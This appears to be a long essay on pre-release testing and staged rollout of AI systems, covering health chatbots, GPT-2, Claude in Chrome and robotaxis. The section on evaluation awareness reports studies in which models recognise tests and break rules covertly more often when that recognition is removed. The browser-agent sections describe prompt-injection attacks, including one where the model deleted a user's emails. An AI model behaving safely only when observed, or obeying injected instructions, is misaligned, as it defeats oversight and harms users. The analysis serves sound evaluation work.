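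*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* provides some evidence about later models. In this blinded comparison on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. This is encouraging because most of the earlier errors involved asthma. But the study used different cases and did not test the Health feature, so the fall from 52% to 8% does not measure OpenAI's progress.

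### Members of the public using a chatbot

A model can give good advice in a test and still fail to help, because the person using it has to describe the problem and act on the answer. Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read everyday descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, then tried to name a relevant condition and choose a next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

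The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that people using the models identified the condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time. They did no better than the control group.

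Most of the models' advantage at recognising conditions therefore disappeared when people used them. Accuracy on the next step fell less, partly because the models weren't very good at it on their own. A gate that required 90% accuracy on conditions would have passed the models, although people without them did at least as well as people who used them.

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the failures both to users who left out information or misread the answer and to models that gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. In one scenario, a user described "the worst headache I've ever had" and the model told them to go to the emergency room. Another user described the same life-threatening illness without that phrase, and the model suggested aspirin and rest.

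Bean and colleagues also had another language model play the user, and found that these conversations went better than the ones with people and did not predict where people would fail. A simulated patient tends to report its symptoms completely and clearly because its instructions list them. Hippocratic AI's human actors are probably a better test in this respect, but nurses pretending to be patients still know which symptoms matter.

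OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. That is a fair objection to using these figures for a 2026 product, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models ask more follow-up questions. But someone would have to run the experiment again to show how well people do with the newer models.

In the Oxford study, the control group used search engines and their own judgement and did as well as people with a chatbot. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, offered a common defence of health chatbots when he told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that their advice is much better than nothing and better than a second cousin's. He may be right about the advice, but the study compared chatbots with a stronger alternative than no help.

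### An aid for clinicians in Nairobi

The results were better when trained clinicians used a language model in their normal work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied the tool AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, so the evidence is not independent.

AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford study. It checked the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible safety problem. The clinician made every decision. The study of AI Consult covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not.

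Physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 17%. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

The reviewers worked from written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation. The study still measured the tool with its real users, patients and time pressure, which vignettes cannot do.

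It also showed that the result depended only partly on the model's quality. At first, clinicians often finished a visit without resolving a red signal. After the clinics introduced coaching and tracked how staff used the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red signal fell from over a third to about a fifth. A pre-release test of the model would have given the same score in both periods.

The two studies measured different things, so they can't show that clinicians benefit from language models and the public doesn't. But the difference in setting is a plausible explanation for their different results. At Penda, a clinician had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, and could ignore bad advice. In the Oxford study, untrained users had to assess the situation, pick out the relevant facts and judge the advice themselves. If OpenAI tested a model with clinicians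 and then gave it to patients, it would be relying on results from the easier setting.

The clinic should therefore test the refill line with actual patients before removing the nurse. Patients could make real calls while a nurse listens and approves each renewal. The clinic would find out whether patients understand the agent's questions, mention a new medicine without being asked, and follow the agent's advice.

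### When a model recognises a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Training may have rewarded cautious or tidy answers to prompts with certain features, so the model may respond differently to ordinary messages that lack them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. The models were asked directly whether each item was a test, so the scores don't show that they normally considered the question or acted on the answer.

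*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning, covert rule-breaking became more common. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the model believing it was being tested, although the experiments don't show exactly how much.

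The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in early testing. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't treat the result as a pass, because it didn't think it could learn much without substantial further work.

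These studies mostly concern deception and rule-breaking, so they don't show that health models give safer advice in tests. The Mount Sinai prompt looked very much like an exam, with four options and a fixed answer format, but ChatGPT Health still under-triaged the asthma cases, so even if it recognised the test, it wasn't cautious enough. Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention evaluation awareness as one reason the format might matter, but they didn't measure it, and a model can also respond to a format without recognising that it is being tested.

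If an agent can recognise tests, a pass could be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose the refill agent handles 3,000 independent test calls without a harmful error, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. If it recognised 60% of them as tests and was more careful on those, only the other 1,200 are evidence about ordinary calls, and the bound rises to 0.25%. If it recognised 95%, the remaining 150 calls give a bound of 2%. Even these bounds could be too low, because a caller who tries to talk the agent into an early refill of a sedative is easier to recognise as a tester than one who wants more blood-pressure tablets, so the calls the agent took for real would be mostly the easy ones.

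Developers can check whether a model can tell tests from real use by giving it a mixture of test calls and real ones, with the patients' consent, and asking it to sort them. If it can, the developer should find out what gives the tests away, such as perfect grammar or a suspiciously complete medical history, and rewrite them. A model that fails to sort the calls might still behave differently in tests, so the developer also needs to compare its behaviour. The same reviewers could judge test calls and supervised live calls without knowing which is which, comparing only similar calls, such as those in which the patient mentions a new medicine. If the agent asks about interactions in 99% of those test calls and 90% of the live ones, the clinic should base its decision on the 90%.

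## Opening a feature in steps

Nobody can compare test calls with live ones until some patients use the feature. In a staged release, the developer makes that comparison while the feature's mistakes can reach only a few people. The developer uses the test to decide whether to open the feature at all, then uses each stage to look for problems the test missed.

Starting with a small number of calls limits the harm to patients, but it also makes a rare problem easy to miss. Suppose the refill agent has passed its test but still makes a dangerous mistake in one call in 2,000, because real patients do something that no tester imitated. If a group of clinics opened the line to 20,000 calls a month, it should expect about ten such mistakes in the first month. If it started with 1,000 calls, it would have a 61% chance of seeing none.

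A developer can widen access by admitting more users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health's waitlist, or by letting the feature operate in more places, as robotaxi companies do when they add roads. It can also release more capable versions, allow more kinds of action, or reduce supervision.

### GPT-2's four sizes

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous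 to release?*, 2019).

OpenAI seems to have adopted this schedule only after the first release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the company first decided to withhold the full model and changed to a staged release in May. In February, the digital-rights group EFF had complained that OpenAI was withholding its research "with no date or plan for final release". EFF also objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI* that the best protection was to make the technology widely known, because people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust edited photographs. He thought OpenAI should commit to a date if it still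 wanted a delay.

Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but few explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing the necessary code. They acknowledge that this monitoring can miss skilled groups, such as state-backed ones. OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to its larger models to study how convincing and biased the text was, how extremists could use it and how easily software could detect it.

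When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, it said that a partner's findings or misuse of that version could change its plan to release the largest one. It didn't specify which findings or how much misuse. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Withholding it was also becoming pointless, since OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

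Other findings were less reassuring. One partner showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector of generated text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but in November its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI released the model anyway, along with the detector. The decision was defensible because others could build the same thing, but OpenAI had published no rule that would have let anyone predict it.

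Critics disagreed about whether the delay had helped. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 after finishing a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. In November, when larger models from other developers were already available, OpenAI similarly said it had completed the staged release partly to give the field a test case.

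The absence of visible misuse doesn't show that staging prevented any, because GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals. OpenAI also couldn't undo a step, since people could keep any model they had downloaded. Even a developer that at first runs a model only on its own servers can lose the ability to undo a step if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

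### A browser agent with 1,000 users

Anthropic had more control over Claude in Chrome, a browser extension whose model runs on Anthropic's servers. The extension lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms, using accounts the user has already logged in to. This makes prompt injection much more dangerous than in a chatbot that can only reply with text. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake security email included instructions to delete messages, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

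Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes the first stage, which opened in August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan. Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial sites, adult content and pirated material. By default, Claude asked before publishing, buying anything or sharing personal data.

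Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios, in an autonomous mode with fewer of these confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the new safeguards and 11.2% after. If cases from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed earlier for the refill calls, the 123 cases are equivalent to about 62 independent ones, and the true success rate for attacks of this kind with the safeguards could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%.

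Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including instructions hidden in invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles. The success rate of these attacks fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic didn't report the number of attempts, which matters because the sample may have been small. Five successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%, and no successes in 14 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

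Anthropic wanted figures like 11.2% to be "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but it set no specific threshold. It opened the pilot because internal tests couldn't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious text appears on real pages.

### How access widened

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the steps up to December 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the general release in 2026.

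| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue while the user is in another tab |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs, new default model |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and plans that Claude completes without asking again |
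| 18 December | All paid plans | Recorded workflows, control from the desktop app |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Automatic approval of actions that Claude judges safe |

Most steps gave Claude new abilities as well as new users, which makes the evidence from the previous step a weaker guide to the next. Someone who watches Claude click through a page may notice that it has gone to the wrong site, but a task scheduled for the middle of the night may run with nobody watching. A developer that wants to learn from each stage should expand either the audience or the abilities, not both at once. Otherwise, if incidents increase, it won't know which change caused them.

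The release notes for the two September steps describe new features but report no attack rates. Before the November step, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Sonnet 4, the launch safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 13.8% to 10.7%, although they had halved it in the August test. Improved safeguards cut it to 2.0%, or 1.4% with the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic said this progress informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Subscribers could also choose the smaller Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 2.4%.

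If the launch safeguards were still in place in September, Anthropic gave the extension to ten times as many people when the extension was only slightly better protected against this kind of attacker than the model alone. In that case, the pilot's other limits, such as the blocked sites, would have mattered more than the safeguards being tested.

### Attack rates from different tests

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on an internal test that combines known effective attack techniques. This can't be compared directly with the 11.2% from the pilot, because the two figures come from different tests and Anthropic has kept changing the attacks.

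| Test | Model | With fewer or no safeguards | With the safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 123 cases | not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Pilot, four browser-specific attack types | not stated | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Later test of known techniques | Opus 4.8 | not given | below 0.08% |
| General release, attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
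| General release, attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.5 show that a low rate of successful attacks in one test is not a general measure of safety. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks in the November test and 16.7%, about twelve times the rate, in the test for the general release. Anthropic also changed the grader and the model's reasoning settings, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

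Anthropic retired the test it had developed for the pilot because no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. This was right, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is safer. The harder test gives better evidence of progress, since Anthropic ran old and new models on the same attacks. With current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity.

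An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a Gray Swan test in which the rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These general tests don't measure the extension with all its safeguards. But real attackers can also send many emails or plant text on many pages, so a persistent attacker may still have a good chance of success even when the rate per attempt is low.

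### From blocking financial sites to asking permission

Anthropic's safety page no longer lists financial sites as blocked. Instead, Claude asks for permission before opening one. But Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. The safety page is probably more current, since it describes the newer automatic approval.

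Replacing the block with a permission request weakens protection against an attacker who has fooled the model. The block would still work in that case, but the request works only if the user recognises the danger. Someone who wants to check a bank balance will naturally say yes, and an instruction Claude picked up from an earlier page could then affect what it does on the bank's site.

Anthropic has not published a separate attack rate for financial sites on either page. It still strongly advises users not to manage financial accounts with the extension, and it prohibits Claude from trading stocks. Users who grant permission can use the extension on financial sites, but managing money there remains outside its intended use. A clinic would create the same problem if it let the refill agent open the records of patients on controlled drugs but asked staff not to use the agent for those patients.

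### Willison's objection

On the day the pilot opened, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) that nobody could build such an extension safely. He called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it made sense to release a browser agent without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks. Still, he credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach he had seen.

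The 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed, so the risk to a user also depends on how often Claude encounters one. Suppose it encounters an attack in one task in 10,000. With 1,000 users each giving it ten tasks a day, an attack would succeed about once every nine days. With a million users, over 100 would succeed each day, and criminals would have more reason to write them. Keeping the pilot small therefore partly answers Willison's objection, but it doesn't justify opening the extension to everyone while 11.2% of attacks still succeed.

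The default confirmations reduced the risk further, as Willison recognised, but people get tired of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) notes that users tend to ignore excessive prompts. Anthropic has since moved much of this judgement from the user to software. A separate classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. According to 9to5Mac's *Claude’s Chrome side panel is now a full Cowork session*, Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data. Fewer prompts may mean that users read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic still holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, according to its safety page.

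The results on the harder test are much better than Willison's prediction would suggest, but they come from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says it monitors real use for attacks and adds those it finds to the library it trains its models on, so real use has probably improved the safeguards. But when it announced the wider releases, it didn't say how many attacks users had met or how many had succeeded, although a pilot, unlike a test, can supply those figures.

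### What each step needs

Before each step, the developer should write down an entry condition, a minimum exposure, a stop rule and a way back.

The entry condition is the evidence required before a step, and it should match what the step changes. If the refill line is about to take calls at night, good results from daytime calls aren't enough, because callers may be sleepier and sicker and no doctor's office is open. If the clinic is about to stop approving each renewal in advance, it needs to know how often the nurse had to correct the agent.

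The minimum exposure is the amount of use the developer must observe before moving on. It should be a number of calls or tasks, because a feature may get too little use in a month to test it. Utah's contract with Doctronic, for example, counts patients instead of weeks. The clinic needs about 6,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that occurs once in 2,000 calls. At 40 calls a day, three weeks would give it only 840 calls and a 34% chance.

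The early users also need to resemble the later ones. Anthropic had good reason to exclude people with sensitive setups from its pilot, but the pilot therefore provided little evidence about them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly to cover a wider range of uses. Outside auditors would also be less likely to fear losing access for publishing embarrassing results.

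A stop rule states what result will close the feature or return it to the previous stage. Suppose the clinic accepts minor errors in 1% of calls, or about ten in 1,000. It could decide in advance to stop at 16 errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would reach that limit by chance about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would reach it about 84% of the time. The clinic can stop at the sixteenth error, even if it hasn't completed all 1,000 calls. For a severe error, such as missed chest pain, one case should be enough to close the line while someone investigates. An occasional false alarm would take up a few days of nurses' time, but that is a small loss compared with a second missed heart attack.

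A developer's plan for withdrawing a feature has to work when it is needed. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), begin restoring access on 1 July. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 once it had published the model's weights. The clinic can switch off its agent in seconds, but patients will keep calling, so it needs nurses who can take over and a list of the renewals the agent had started but not finished. If the clinic has already moved those nurses to other jobs, it may keep a faulty agent running because nobody else can take the calls.

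### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini. About three weeks later it stopped Gemini from making images of people, a capability it restored later that year. Users had found that requests for historical scenes, such as German soldiers in 1943, could produce images of people whose race did not fit the setting. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

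The tuning made sense for a request such as "a person walking a dog", where always showing people of one race would be a fault. The tuned model would have done well on a test made up of such requests, even though it failed on historical ones. Google needed test cases of both kinds, and it learned which were missing only after opening the feature to the public.

Google turned off only the part that had failed, so users could still make pictures of landscapes or animals. It had not published a stop rule, and it acted after the images spread on social media. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said within days that he hoped to have the feature back in a few weeks, but it took six months.

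In late August, Google began to reopen the feature with a new image model, Imagen 3. It started with paying subscribers and requests in English, and did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or images of children. Google said it had improved its test sets and red-teaming, but its announcement included no results or pass mark, so subscribers could not tell from it whether Gemini still got historical scenes wrong.

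## Automated driving: one set of conditions at a time

Makers of automated cars also release them in steps, but they define each step by where and when the car may drive. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to drive in. For example, a robotaxi might carry passengers on city streets at any hour but stay off freeways and suspend service in dense fog. The company adds a city, a type of road or a kind of weather after gathering evidence about it.

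Companies can enforce these limits more strictly than the limits on most chatbot features. Software plans the route on a map, so a company can keep its cars off freeways by removing freeways from the map, regardless of how well the cars drive. A passenger can't get the car to take one by asking. By contrast, people without access to ChatGPT's health space could ask the ordinary chatbot their health questions. Under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-entry zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

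The gate is less reliable for conditions that aren't on the map. The car has to detect a flooded lane or a row of cones with its own sensors, so the limit depends on the software it is supposed to restrain. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem with floods. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a software repair, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. The tighter limits were apparently not enough, because a month later SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

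### California's sequence of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test with a safety driver who can take over, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each test phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV adopted these rules in April 2026 and is phasing in some of them.

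The mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, or about one in 530,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage is better understood as a minimum exposure, with most of the evidence for safety coming from the safety case.

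A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), has to approve new passenger service. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo then asked the CPUC, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to accept an updated passenger safety plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* approved the request on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval.

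Regulators keep some control after deployment. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without revoking its permit.

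### How Waymo approves a release

Within the limits of its permits, Waymo decides for itself when a release is ready to use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the company's twelve acceptance criteria. The evidence comes from simulation, closed courses, public roads and earlier releases that are similar enough to be relevant.

In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo puts its software in conflicts that other road users start and compares the outcome with that of a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the road. The software gains credit in scenarios where it does better than the reference driver and loses credit where it does worse, and it must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios.

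A separate criterion is the predicted rate of crashes per million miles at each level of severity. Engineers estimate it from real collisions and simulations of how near misses could have turned out, then compare it with an adjusted rate for human drivers. Other criteria cover traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop or get stranded where they shouldn't. Some cover the engineering process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis and dealt with the bugs they found.

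The owner of each test method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins.

The board approves releases with conditions. It can exclude certain weather, start with a few cars, limit the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a less familiar city. A mileage limit is useful when the crash rate is uncertain, because expected harm is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven.

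Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so an outsider can't check whether a release met its targets. No criterion has formal priority, and the committee combines the results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues argue reasonably that no single test covers every risk. But combining results by judgement makes it easier to excuse one bad result because the others are good, and a hard limit on severe errors would prevent that. They do say that single events have blocked deployments in the past.

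### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that their rate is no higher.

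A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. California DMV (2026) counted just over 9 million test miles by all permit holders in a year, and at that pace 275 million miles would take about 30 years.

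Developers partly avoid this problem by measuring more common events. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a company needs only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its cars match human drivers on injuries. It then has to assume that deaths fall along with injuries. This is plausible if both come from the same mistakes, but a car could be very good at avoiding low-speed collisions and still drive into a closed freeway lane.

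Simulation supplies more of the rare cases, if engineers have thought of them and modelled them accurately. Companies can also release the car on a small scale and check their predictions against its record. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving can't establish that a car is safe before release, and recommend new test methods and regulations that adapt as evidence arrives.

Another argument is that waiting for proof leads to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. However, someone would first have to know that the cars were 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take more than 20 billion miles of driving.

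Waymo's recent crash figures are encouraging. The company claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

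The size of the improvement depends on the human figure used for comparison. People don't report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock estimate 103 injuries per 100 million miles when unreported crashes are included. A rate 82% below that estimate would be only 76% below the reported rate. An average over all of Waymo's driving also can't show how safe its cars are on freeways, where it has carried the public only since late 2025. And crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash.

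### Freeways, from employees to the public

Waymo's freeway service shows how a new condition can pass through every stage and still have to close.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Waymo starts driverless freeway rides in Phoenix for its employees |
| November 2025 | It opens freeway rides to members of the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
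| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area, and Waymo stops freeway service the next day |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service with new software |
| 5 and 6 November | Three cars enter a closed part of Route 101, and another tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |

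Employees were reasonable first passengers because the person in the back seat has little effect on how the car drives. But 22 months of employee rides did not prevent the construction-zone problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's system as far back as March 2022, which suggests that the weakness existed the whole time. A service may encounter few closed lanes while it is small but will encounter more as it grows.

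The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, others may too. Miles without an incident are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they would be if the cars failed independently, just as test calls are weaker evidence when they resemble each other.

Waymo changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help more. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened after these corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Whatever tests the new software passed in June were therefore not enough.

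The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The order covers deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so it has returned to the first stage for California freeways. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets there, and it has also paused freeway rides in other states. To regain permission, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has not announced a pass mark.

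### School buses and Cruise

A change to one part of the software can also make previously safe behaviour unsafe. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes some Waymo cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then passed it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

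Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then moved on because the software determined that they were in a school bus's way. Two of Waymo's acceptance criteria, obeying traffic law and not impeding traffic, conflicted here, so testing each one separately could have missed the fault. Cars tested on the road in the summer would also have encountered few school buses.

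According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies its full review to safety-relevant software updates, so this release should have gone through it. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a repair between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles that already had the repair. The recall report mentions no limit on driving near schools in the eight weeks between the first case and the end of the repair, although such a limit would have been easy to set on a map.

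The failure at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did much more harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but the software had misclassified the collision. A collision-avoidance test that ended when the car first stopped would have missed the dragging, which was the most avoidable part of the accident.

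The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. TechYes (2023) reports that Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and that the DMV told it the steps to apply for reinstatement. According to a background paper for the California State Assembly, the DMV had already made another company, Pony.ai, go back to using safety drivers after one of its cars hit barriers in the road. Cruise changed its software so that its cars would stay stopped after similar crashes, but it had not reopened its driverless service when General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

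### What carries over to language models

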